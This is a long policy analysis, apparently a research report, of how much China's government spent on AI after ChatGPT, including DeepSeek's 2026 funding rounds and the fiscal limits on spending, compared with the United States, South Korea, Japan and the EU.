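The harshest pressure comes from buy-back clauses, which appear in more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals. If the company fails to list on a stock exchange by a set date, or misses a target for revenue or valuation, it must buy back the investor's shares with interest. A company that took 50 million yuan at 8 percent interest would owe about 73 million after five years, when it had already shown that it could not raise money. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, and founders who cannot pay may be put on a national blacklist of debtors. China's Supreme People's Court has advised that investors must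 use the right within six months, so a fund that waits longer could lose its claim.

Wang describes the 2020s, when stock market listings had become harder to get. The pressure was probably weaker in 2017, when foreign investors were plentiful and a New York listing was a realistic goal. But officials' short terms are part of China's system of local government, and more money from Beijing would not lengthen them.

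### The case for the rush

Wang thinks Chinese technology funding wastes money but builds industries quickly, and this is also the best argument for impatient investors. Unitree, a robot maker founded in Hangzhou in 2016, was little known for several years. After the industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, Unitree quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors. It has since applied to list in Shanghai at a valuation of 42 billion yuan. More than 150 companies entered the same market within two years, and most of them will probably fail.

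Facial recognition is an older example with a clearer result. Singer and Sheehan report that SenseTime, Megvii (the company behind Face++) and CloudWalk dominated the world market in the early 2020s. The police and other public bodies were ready customers, and the technology worked well enough to sell. When a product already works and has buyers, impatience does little harm and may even help, because companies compete to install it. The drawback is that many companies fail. Wang cites a count of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years, though many of them may have been AI firms in name only.

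### The surprise of ChatGPT

China's 2017 AI plan aimed to match the most advanced countries by 2020, and many in the Communist Party believed that China had done so. Singer and Sheehan argue that this confidence made leaders more willing to punish technology companies from 2020. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it obvious that China had fallen behind in language models despite years of heavy investment.

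The 2017 plan called for computing models "with natural language understanding at the core", but this was one aim in a long list that included swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and driverless vehicles. Google researchers published the transformer, the design ChatGPT is built on, in June 2017, while officials in Beijing were finishing the plan. China's leaders at the time mostly thought of AI as a set of separate tools for surveillance, speech recognition and factories.

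The way the state distributed its money made a Chinese ChatGPT even less likely. The $184 billion averages about $19 million per AI firm over as long as two decades. That is plenty for a company that sells cameras to a city government, but OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 alone. Language models were much cheaper to develop before 2022, but they had few customers, so a fund manager who had to show results within five years had little reason to back one. Although OpenAI's money came mainly from private backers, private investors in China also missed the opportunity, so the episode is weak evidence that governments in particular choose badly. It is better evidence that a state can spend heavily on AI without reaching the frontier. Baidu, a private company, released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT.

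## China's public spending on AI since ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

Beijing based its 2017 AI plan on forecasts of what the technology would earn. By 2026 it had actual results, so the years since ChatGPT are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether China spends more once AI pays. The test is imperfect because the gains are obvious in the AI industry's sales but still small in national growth.

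### What AI has added to China's economy

China's AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent from the year before (Tang, 2026, *China's AI industry scale exceeds $167 billion in 2025, up 40%*). The figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute. If officials still define the core industry as they did in the 2017 plan, the industry passed that plan's 2030 target five years early.

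Much of this growth came from spending by companies preparing to use or sell AI. Infrastructure made up 38 percent of the industry and grew by 59 percent, while applications made up 55 percent and grew by 22 percent. These figures imply that infrastructure accounted for about half of the year's increase and applications for about a third. A server sale is income for the seller, but the buyer still has to earn the money back.

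In November 2026, a research team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, estimated that AI investment would add less than 0.4 percentage points to China's growth that year and nearly 1.3 points to American growth, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. The American estimate covers only the big cloud companies, while the Chinese one covers all firms, so the gap would probably be wider if both covered the same kinds of firms.

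Neither estimate measures productivity. A new data centre adds to GDP in the year a company builds it, even if no one later finds a good use for it. Evidence on use is limited. An industry ministry official said in December 2026 that more than 30 percent of large manufacturers had adopted AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, but adoption can mean anything from a chatbot in the sales office to a redesigned production line. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called for more public confidence after claims spread online that China was failing to use AI productively.

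China's AI industry is growing fast but has not yet lifted the economy much. The choices officials in Beijing have made since 2022 are good evidence of how they treat such an industry, but weaker evidence of what they would do if AI raised productivity enough to add a percentage point or two to annual growth.

### The measures in order

China first responded to ChatGPT in 2023 by softening a regulation, which cost nothing. It set up the third phase of its chip fund 18 months after ChatGPT's release and its national AI fund 26 months after. The United States also took 26 months to fund Strategic Computing after Japan's announcement.

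In December 2024 Beijing also announced AI Plus, its policy of spreading AI through industry, services and government. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", meaning a slogan that gave ministries no specific duties but made it easier for others to raise money in its name. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, responded with a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027. In summer 2025 the central government issued guidance on carrying out AI Plus. At the end of that year it launched a national venture guidance fund of 100 billion yuan, which backs young firms in many technologies.

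The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. Paul Triolo, another contributor, points to instructions that could lead to substantial spending. Officials are to buy computing services, lease computing capacity, consider building very large computing clusters and lower the cost of compute for smaller firms. The plan also calls for national R&D spending to grow by at least 7 percent a year, which is slower than the 8.2 percent growth in 2025, before the plan.

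| Measure | Date | Size | How it compares with a sharp increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing vouchers | Throughout the period | 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's computing bill; no national total | Unknown |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan over 13 years, all for AI | Money moved from the chip fund |
| AI Plus | December 2024, guidance in 2025 | No single budget | Unknown |
| National venture guidance fund | End of 2025 | 100 billion yuan for many technologies | New money, AI share unknown |
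| Floor for national R&D growth | March 2026 | 7 percent a year, all fields, public and private | 1.2 times in three years |
| Central science budget | March 2026 | 426 billion yuan, up 10 percent, all fields | 1.3 times in three years |
| Computing networks | July 2026 | 4 trillion yuan expected from 2026 to 2030 | Public share unknown |

### The trillions for computing

The largest numbers appeared in June 2026, when the press reported that government agencies were drafting a two trillion yuan ($295bn) plan for a nationwide network of linked computing hubs. The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) called it Beijing's most aggressive effort yet to lay the foundations for Chinese AI. The draft covers five years and would require 80 percent domestic technology, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to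 shut out Nvidia* (2026).

In July Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), gave a figure twice as large. Jiang expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the industry ministry planned 3.8 trillion yuan for "information infrastructure", which also includes communication networks, over the same years, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026).

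These three figures overlap, so adding them would count the same data centres several times. The Fakti article *China invests a whopping $1.45 trillion in AI* reports a target for the size of AI-related industries, 10 trillion yuan by 2030, as investment. The State Council set that target in 2017.

The 4 trillion yuan also looks less impressive beside what companies already intend to spend. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, projects that 13 listed or large Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2027. That spending would equal more than half of the agency's five-year figure. The two counts may differ in scope, for example in whether they include data centres abroad. Even so, most of the investment the agency counted seems to have been coming anyway.

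The ministry's target for computing capacity also does not commit the state to speeding up. China had 2,180 exaflops of AI computing in June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), 177 percent more than a year earlier. The ministry wants 9,800 by 2030, which requires growth of about 40 percent a year, far slower than the recent pace. Actual growth may well be faster, because Chinese officials often set targets that they expect to beat.

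Beijing also builds data centres to support the wider economy. The NDRC wants investment in six networks, including computing, water, power and underground pipes, to raise domestic demand and stabilise growth. It expects more investment in the pipes (5 trillion yuan) than in computing. Because the government wants construction work during the property slump, it will build data centres whether or not AI has paid off yet.

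### Whether this is a sharp increase

The central science budget and the R&D floor clearly fall short of one, and so does bank lending. Triolo notes that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. That is about 11 percent more than a year earlier, if the definition has not changed, and a slower rise than the year before. In March 2026 some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. Three years at that rate would slightly more than double the loans, and only some of them would go to AI.

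State investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data in Lazarus (2026), *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. These counts don't show how much the state invested or how much of the increase came after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Total investment in Chinese AI companies fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $10 billion or $11 billion a year since 2024, so the state has become more prominent partly because private investors have left.

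The only public money certain to be for AI is the national AI fund, which averages less than 5 billion yuan a year, and the roughly 29 billion yuan that state investors put into DeepSeek in 2026. The AI share of the science budget is a guess. If it were a tenth, the upper share that Acharya and Arnold used for applied research in 2018, it would come to about 43 billion yuan a year, less than a twentieth of what Rhodium Group's 13 companies plan to spend in 2026. The largest unknown is probably AI spending by the state-owned telecoms operators, which are among the 13. Their spending, or spending through vouchers and local projects, could be rising sharply without appearing in any budget.

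The effect of the public money is even harder to determine. Computing capacity nearly tripled in a year, but companies paid for most of it, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they would have built without state help.

### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's fundraising shows more clearly than budget figures how state money reaches a leading Chinese developer. The company became famous in early 2025 with R1, a low-cost model whose success caused American technology shares to fall. Until 2026 its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started.

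According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the press reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. Within weeks the reported valuation had risen to between $45 billion and $50 billion, and reports named the Big Fund as the lead investor. Lazarus treated the deal as done and wrote, incorrectly, that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government.

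When DeepSeek's round closed in June, Liang was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan of a total of about 51 billion. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) contrasts this with the earlier speculation about the Big Fund. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The national AI fund contributed only about 980 million, roughly a fiftieth of the total, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). That fund draws on the Big Fund, so chip-fund money did reach DeepSeek indirectly.

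The terms favoured Liang. All investors except the national AI fund had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, could not sell for five years and got no votes. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that the fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with votes and without the five-year restriction. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that these details come from anonymous sources and that Reuters could not confirm them.

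At the reported valuation, 980 million yuan buys about a quarter of one percent of DeepSeek, too little for the state fund to outvote other shareholders. Still, the fund got terms that Tencent could not. Beijing may have wanted to be a formal shareholder more than to pay for DeepSeek's computing.

A second funding round followed almost immediately. DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026) gives two reasons, citing the technology publication The Information: high-end Nvidia chips were getting more expensive, and DeepSeek wanted a cushion in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

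| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | 351 to 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, CATL 5 billion | Tencent and CATL 10 billion each, China Mobile and CITIC Securities about 8 billion each |
| Share from state investors | About 2 percent | About 27 percent |
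| State money | About 1 billion yuan | About 28 billion yuan |
| Votes for outside investors | National AI fund only | None through the new partnership |

HK01's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資後 逾3500億元人民幣估值意外曝光！* derives the lower first-round valuation from stock-exchange filings by two companies that had invested indirectly. For the second round, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company registration records listing 31 new partners in a vehicle that holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. The new partners include the state telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom. The investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life also took part.

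The state's exact share is uncertain. The Information puts it at 27 percent, while 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* says only that it was more than a fifth. The same newspaper reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the partnership structure. Those who joined got no more say than the private investors. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* estimates that Liang still holds about 67 percent of the company.

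State money in DeepSeek rose about 28-fold in five months, the clearest jump in public AI money in this period. Outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing ordered the investments, because state-owned companies often have both political and commercial reasons to invest. CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing and can expect to earn fees from it. China Mobile rents out computing capacity and may want DeepSeek as a customer.

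Beraja and colleagues found that when both government and private investors backed an AI firm, the government had usually invested first. DeepSeek's funding came in the opposite order. Its founder, Tencent and CATL provided most of the first round, and state companies invested heavily only after the valuation had risen sharply. This fits the visible-returns explanation, in which public money follows a success that others have already funded. It does not fit the substitution explanation, since DeepSeek had more offers than it could accept.

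### Support when behind, control when ahead

Singer and Sheehan argue instead that China's leaders loosen the rules and support companies when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten control when they think it is strong. The need for economic growth also pushes leaders to loosen the rules, because they can't risk frightening the country's most dynamic firms.

Their history fits this well up to 2024. In 2020 and 2021, when leaders were confident about AI and the economy was rebounding, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. Then ChatGPT appeared, growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In April 2023 the internet regulator still drafted a rule that would have made developers guarantee that their training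 data and everything their models produced were true and accurate, which nobody could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was much milder.

DeepSeek's R1 model broke the pattern by restoring leaders' confidence while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan, writing in July 2025, did not predict whether that confidence or the weak economy would have more influence on policy. Early signs of control included new rules for labelling AI-generated content. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened the company's potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports.

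The government tightened its control further in 2026. In late April the NDRC told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its approval, Lazarus reports. The trigger was Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots. But state support grew in the same months, through the Five-Year Plan, the computing networks and the state companies' investment in DeepSeek. The simple version of the cycle, in which support and control replace each other, therefore doesn't fit 2025 and 2026.

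One reason may be that Beijing now wants a different kind of control. In 2020 and 2021 regulators targeted the power and profits of companies at home, while the newer measures mostly keep technology, staff and ownership inside the country. A government that wants to fund a company has good reason to guard it in this way. The account also always explained regulation better than spending, since the second phase of the chip fund was investing throughout the crackdown on internet companies.

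The account is also hard to disprove, because it uses two causes to explain only three turning points, and researchers have to infer what leaders felt from what they did. It is hard to tell, for example, whether leaders felt strong in late 2026, when China's AI industry was booming but People's Daily was pleading for confidence. Still, Singer and Sheehan's argument deserves weight because it contradicts a common assumption. If AI became very profitable and China seemed to have caught up, leaders might tighten control before they spent more.

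### Three forecasts of Beijing's next step

A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global argues that China should use state financing to catch up in AI. An internet platform can add users almost for free and becomes more valuable as it grows, while an AI company pays for computing every time someone asks a question and has no such hold on its customers. Most of the benefit goes to the rest of the economy, so private companies invest too little. According to the commentary, an overexcited stock market makes up for this in the United States by funding projects that a sober investor would refuse. China has no such market, so the state has to fill the gap with state funds and bank loans for computing centres. The commentary accepts waste and duplicated projects as better than stagnation.

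This is more a recommendation than a prediction, though the commentary does see signs that policy is moving that way. The reasons it gives for China's low investment weaken its case, because money cannot remove export controls, and subsidies would not change the low wages that make it less profitable to replace workers with AI. Its claim that capital markets are dull is already out of date. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's computing card market projected to hit 1.44 trillion yuan by 2029*. That total is far above PitchBook's and probably includes much more, but DeepSeek turned investors away in the autumn, which suggests that capital is not scarce.

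In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Caixin columnist Chen Changhua (2026) expects Beijing to be cautious and finds the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country that made seven of the 28 smartest language models. He attributes this to concern about jobs. Some 42 percent of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and many are heading for the entry-level work that AI may automate first. The state therefore funds industrial automation ahead of cutting-edge models, and developers have to rely on revenue from customers.

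The experts in DigiChina's collection read the plan very differently. Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of the whole industrial strategy. Both readings can be right, because a government can mention AI 52 times and still be referring more to its use in factories and hospitals than to frontier research. Officials appear to be aware of the worry about jobs. In January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, told a press conference that restructuring did not mean jobs would disappear and that past technological change had created new work. If Chen is right, visible gains from AI could make Beijing more careful, since they would come partly from employing fewer people.

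Rhodium Group expects that any more aggressive state investment would go to chips rather than frontier labs, because Beijing's industrial policy has long favoured chips. Kaidi Gao, an analyst at PitchBook, similarly says the state knows it cannot match Nvidia and so invests where money can make a difference, in semiconductors, computing infrastructure and hardware. The chip funds' experience and the national AI fund's small stake in DeepSeek both support this forecast.

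A few weeks after Rhodium Group published its forecast in September, though, state-owned companies put about 28 billion yuan into a frontier lab. This contradicts the forecast if it covers state money in general, but not if it covers only industrial policy funds. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a lab that wants to compete will spend much of the new money on chips and data centres. DeepSeek's plans for its own data centres suggest that it will do so.

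Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a fourth possibility in the Five-Year Plan, which is to get more out of existing hardware. She thinks advanced chipmaking has become an engineering problem that more state effort can do little to speed up, but the government can decide where data centres go. Local officials have built many without checking demand or grid capacity. State firms and agencies tend to run their own servers, and China's cloud use is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Moving these firms and agencies to shared cloud services and stopping pointless projects would help AI companies and might lower public spending.

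The evidence up to December 2026 best supports a combination of Rhodium Group's and Schaefer's forecasts, in which the state puts more money into chips and computing, the central government controls more closely where it goes, and state companies buy into labs that have already succeeded. A state-financed catch-up on the scale that the Caixin commentary wants would need a bigger change than any measure so far has brought.

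### What the state can afford

China's public finances have worsened just as AI has become a priority. Main budget revenue fell in 2025 for the first time in over 30 years, apart from the pandemic, and the combined central and local deficit across all government budgets reached a record 9 percent of GDP, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Falling factory prices reduce tax receipts, and the property slump has cut local governments' income from land sales. The Commission's staff expect both trends to continue.

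Local governments supply most government science spending and most of the computing vouchers, but many have large debts from projects that earn little, and they cannot raise much more revenue without Beijing's approval. In 2022 and 2023 some could not pay salaries. The central government accounts for only about 15 percent of all government spending and wants to raise that share. A sharp increase in AI spending led by Beijing would therefore have to work differently from the electric-vehicle boom, when cities could offer land and buy stakes in companies themselves.

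This limit constrains spending on computing much more than spending on research. Tripling the national AI fund's yearly outlay would cost about 10 billion yuan, a little over 2 percent of the central science budget. The computing networks would cost four trillion yuan over five years, or 800 billion a year, which is almost twice that budget. That is a good reason for the NDRC to insist that companies will pay.

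Beijing can still use state-owned companies and banks to fund AI, but their money is limited too. To cover budget shortfalls, the government took 55 percent more profit from state-owned companies in 2025 than in 2024, while their total profits fell by 6.3 percent. Profit that China Mobile pays to the treasury is no longer available for data centres or shares in DeepSeek.

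## How the United States and other governments responded, 2022 to 2026

China's response to ChatGPT cannot by itself show whether Beijing was reacting to AI's returns or to a threat. Other governments are a useful comparison because they saw the same product at the same time from different positions. American companies led the field and earned the most from it, so if visible returns drive public AI spending, Washington should have raised its spending fastest. South Korea, Japan and the European Union had no company comparable to OpenAI and depended on foreign suppliers.

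### The federal research budget

Unlike China, the United States publishes a total for government spending on AI research. A federal coordinating programme called NITRD adds up what agencies spend on projects mainly about AI and on the AI part of other computing projects. NITRD has published two series of totals that don't match, and their figures for fiscal 2024 differ by almost $1 billion. American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

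| Fiscal year | Older series | Newer series |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $1.1 billion, enacted | |
| 2021 | $1.5 billion, requested | |
| 2023 | $3.1 billion, actual | |
| 2024 | $3.0 billion, enacted | $3.9 billion, actual |
| 2025 | $3.3 billion, requested | $4.2 billion, estimated |
| 2026 | | $2.8 billion, requested |

The 2020 figure is calculated from the growth rate in NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, and the newer series is the sum of two tables in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

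In the older series, federal AI research funding grew 2.8-fold between 2020 and 2023, just short of a sharp increase. Wider reporting may explain some of the growth, because the later totals include several Defense Department offices. Officials had drawn up the 2023 budget before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After 2023, funding stopped growing in the older series and rose by only 7 percent between 2024 and 2025 in the newer one.

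For 2026 the Trump administration requested a third less for AI research than the 2025 estimate. NITRD explains that agencies usually end up spending more than they request and that the government was looking for savings. Federal computing research as a whole would also have fallen by a third, so AI was not singled out. Funding for projects mainly about AI would have fallen by 22 percent, and funding for the AI parts of other projects by 46 percent. Electronics was the only category that would have grown, by 18 percent, so the US government, like China's, favoured chips.

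Congress rejected the deepest cuts. It gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university computer science, $8.8 billion for 2026, so AI research spending was probably well above the administration's request. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the administration again sought cuts for 2027, requesting $4.0 billion for the NSF, but proposed raising funding for the standards agency's AI work from $56 million to $73 million.

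In 2021 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended spending $32 billion a year on civilian AI research by 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed that figure in May 2024, after ChatGPT had become a commercial success. The 2026 budget request was less than a tenth of that amount, even though it also covered defence research.

Military budgets did not jump either, at least up to fiscal 2025. The Pentagon requested $20.9 billion that year for programmes that use AI, only $25 million more than the year before and $2.4 billion less than in 2023, according to GovWin's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*. GovWin, which sells market research to contractors, counts the whole cost of any programme with some AI in it, so its total can't be used to measure AI spending. A surge should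 still have been visible, though.

### Leaving AI to the companies

NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", which is the substitution explanation stated as policy. The scale of private spending helps explain this. In 2024, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing, more than the entire federal government spent on AI research. American technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

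The administration tried to cut the NSF by more than half, though a government that left models to companies and paid for what they neglect would have protected university research. Private spending can explain why Washington saw no need to match OpenAI, but not the cuts to basic research, which owe more to the administration's objections to how earlier governments had spent the money. In a memo on research priorities, the White House (2025) complained of "years of unfocused Federal investments" and promised to concentrate on economic growth, quality of life and leadership in critical technologies.

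### The CHIPS and Science Act

Congress spent far more on chips than on AI research. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. It provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion in factory subsidies and $11 billion for research run by the Commerce Department. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The credit has no overall limit, so it costs the government more as the industry grows, as China's tax exemption for electric vehicles does.

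Supporters of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act wanted to reduce American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan and to stay ahead of China. Profits from AI had little to do with their support. TSMC was making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona by early 2025, but it had begun building the plant before the law passed, so the subsidies were only partly responsible.

The science half of the law has received much less of its planned money. It authorised $81 billion for the NSF over five years, or about $16 billion a year, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to vote the money separately. The NSF's $8.8 billion for 2026 is little more than half the authorised average. In the same law, Congress paid at once for factories to make products that a foreign power could cut off and left general research to later votes, which is good evidence for the threat explanation.

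### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, using the Energy Department's supercomputers and data. In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal "commitments" to the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026), but the figures that individual agencies gave at the time add up to much less.

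| Source | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | Research awards from its existing budget |
| National Science Foundation | $380 million | 20 automated laboratories |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million for 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027 | Congress had not yet voted the 2027 money |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Spread over several years |
| Companies and other partners | Over $800 million | Not federal money, and partly in kind |

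The NSF figure comes from GovConWire, and the others come from the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The federal items total about $2.2 billion, more than half of it Defense Department money for 2027. Google's contribution is $40 million in cloud credits and use of its AI models.

The Energy Department chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications to its Genesis programme. They share roughly $300 million, about $1 million each, which can support a university team that uses AI to design materials but would pay for very little frontier research. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* treats the programme as a redirection of science spending, and the budget supports this. Like Britain's Alvey Programme, Genesis draws on money that departments already had.

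Congress has provided little money specifically for Genesis. The administration asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new office to oversee it, to come from unspent infrastructure funds. The House Appropriations Committee left this out of the bill it approved in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that the committee supports the mission but wants more detail on its costs. The committee also told the Energy Department that Genesis work must fit the purpose of the programmes that pay for it, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The 2025 budget law had already set aside $150 million for AI models built on the department's scientific data and $115 million for AI in nuclear weapons work.

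The administration justified its research priorities partly by pointing to foreign rivals. The 2025 memo warned that "American dominance is not guaranteed" and that adversaries were mobilising their whole nations, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). DARPA got new money for Strategic Computing in 1983 because of the same kind of argument about Japan, but in 2026 the argument mostly led the government to reallocate existing money.

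### Government stakes in AI companies

AI's commercial success led Washington to discuss how the public might own part of the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked years before ChatGPT whether the government would fund the company, according to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*. By 2025 he was proposing that the government take a stake instead. In April 2026 OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would pay its profits to citizens. In June Trump said his team would look into giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, according to Thubron (2026), *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*.

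By July OpenAI was offering the government 5 percent of its shares and wanted its competitors to do the same. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* valued the stake at nearly $43 billion, about ten times what the federal government spends on AI research in a year. The other companies had not said whether they would take part, and the proposed fund would probably need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to transfer 50 percent of the leading AI companies' shares to a public fund.

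Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* gives several motives for the talks: public fear that AI will destroy jobs, concern that a few firms will keep the profits, and OpenAI's need for good relations with an administration that had just asked it to delay a model. Thubron notes the objection that the government would be both OpenAI's shareholder and its regulator.

Donated shares would transfer value from the companies to the public, so they are not public AI spending. By contrast, Chinese state companies paid about 28 billion yuan for a stake in DeepSeek in 2026. The American government's stake in Intel looks closer to the Chinese model, but it brought little new money. In August 2025 the government took almost 10 percent of the chipmaker in exchange for $8.9 billion in subsidies that it had already awarded but not yet paid. Thubron's figure of $11.1 billion includes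 $2.2 billion that Intel had already received.

### Evidence from defence research

If public research money draws in private money, Washington's restraint may have reduced private research spending too. The best evidence on this comes from defence. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, a paper by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen first circulated in 2019, covers industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France.

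Governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, so a simple comparison of subsidised and unsubsidised industries would mislead. Moretti and his colleagues therefore used changes in military budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. They multiplied the change in a country's total defence research funding by each industry's usual share of it. If aerospace normally receives half of the money and the total rises by $10 billion, the method predicts an extra $5 billion for aerospace, whatever is happening in that industry. They then measured how private research responded to the predicted change.

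A 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by roughly 5 percent. Firms employed more researchers, so the extra money did not simply raise salaries. Productivity also rose. Private research increased in the same industry in other countries too, so part of the benefit went abroad.

Applying these percentages to AI would give implausibly high results. If the government pays for $4 billion of AI research and companies pay for $50 billion, a 10 percent increase in public money would cost $400 million and raise company spending by 5 percent, or $2.5 billion. That is more than $6 for every public dollar. In an industry where the government and companies spend equal amounts, each public dollar would draw in 50 cents. The estimate comes from industries where public money mattered much more than it does in American AI, so it does not justify the higher figure.

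Supply also limits how far the study applies to AI. Defence research mainly needs engineers, whom companies can hire or train over several years, while AI research also needs chips that are already scarce. The study also deliberately uses spending unrelated to profits, while a government reacting to AI's success would be adding money during a boom. The study is a good reason to doubt that public AI money simply displaces private money, but it doesn't give a reliable multiplier for AI.

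### South Korea, Japan and the European Union

The three governments announced very large sums, but the amounts they had actually budgeted were smaller.

| Government | Promised | Budgeted so far |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 150 trillion won for strategic industries over five years, half of it private; about 30 trillion for AI | About 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025 |
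| Japan | 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Nearly 4 trillion yen for chips in fiscal 2021 to 2023; 1.23 trillion for chips and AI in the regular 2026 budget |
| European Union | 200 billion euros, 50 billion of it public | No contracts for its largest planned data centres at the start of 2026 |

South Korea's government tripled its AI budget in one year, to roughly $7 billion for 2026, while its total budget grew by about 8 percent. The AI budget is larger than what the U.S. government spends on AI research, although South Korea's economy is about a sixteenth the size. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the Korean one also pays for spreading AI through factories and public services. Part of it buys Nvidia chips for researchers and start-ups.

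President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, told South Korea's parliament that a day's delay in AI would leave the country a generation behind. He also wanted to reverse a long decline in growth. The profits that the country's memory makers were already earning from AI may have encouraged the increase in government funding. But the increase came under a new president, two and a half years after ChatGPT, so the change of government explains its timing better than either profits or fear of falling behind.

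Japan's plan continued an effort that had begun before ChatGPT. The earlier funding came to nearly 4 trillion yen over three years, or about 1.3 trillion a year. The newer promise of 10 trillion over seven years would be about 1.4 trillion a year, and it includes loans and guarantees. The regular 2026 budget for chips and AI was nearly four times the previous year's, mainly because the government moved money there from the supplementary budgets it passes later in the year. Most of the money goes to chips, including a state-backed attempt by the company Rapidus to make 2-nanometre chips. Officials justify this as economic security and as a way to revive an industry that Japan once led.

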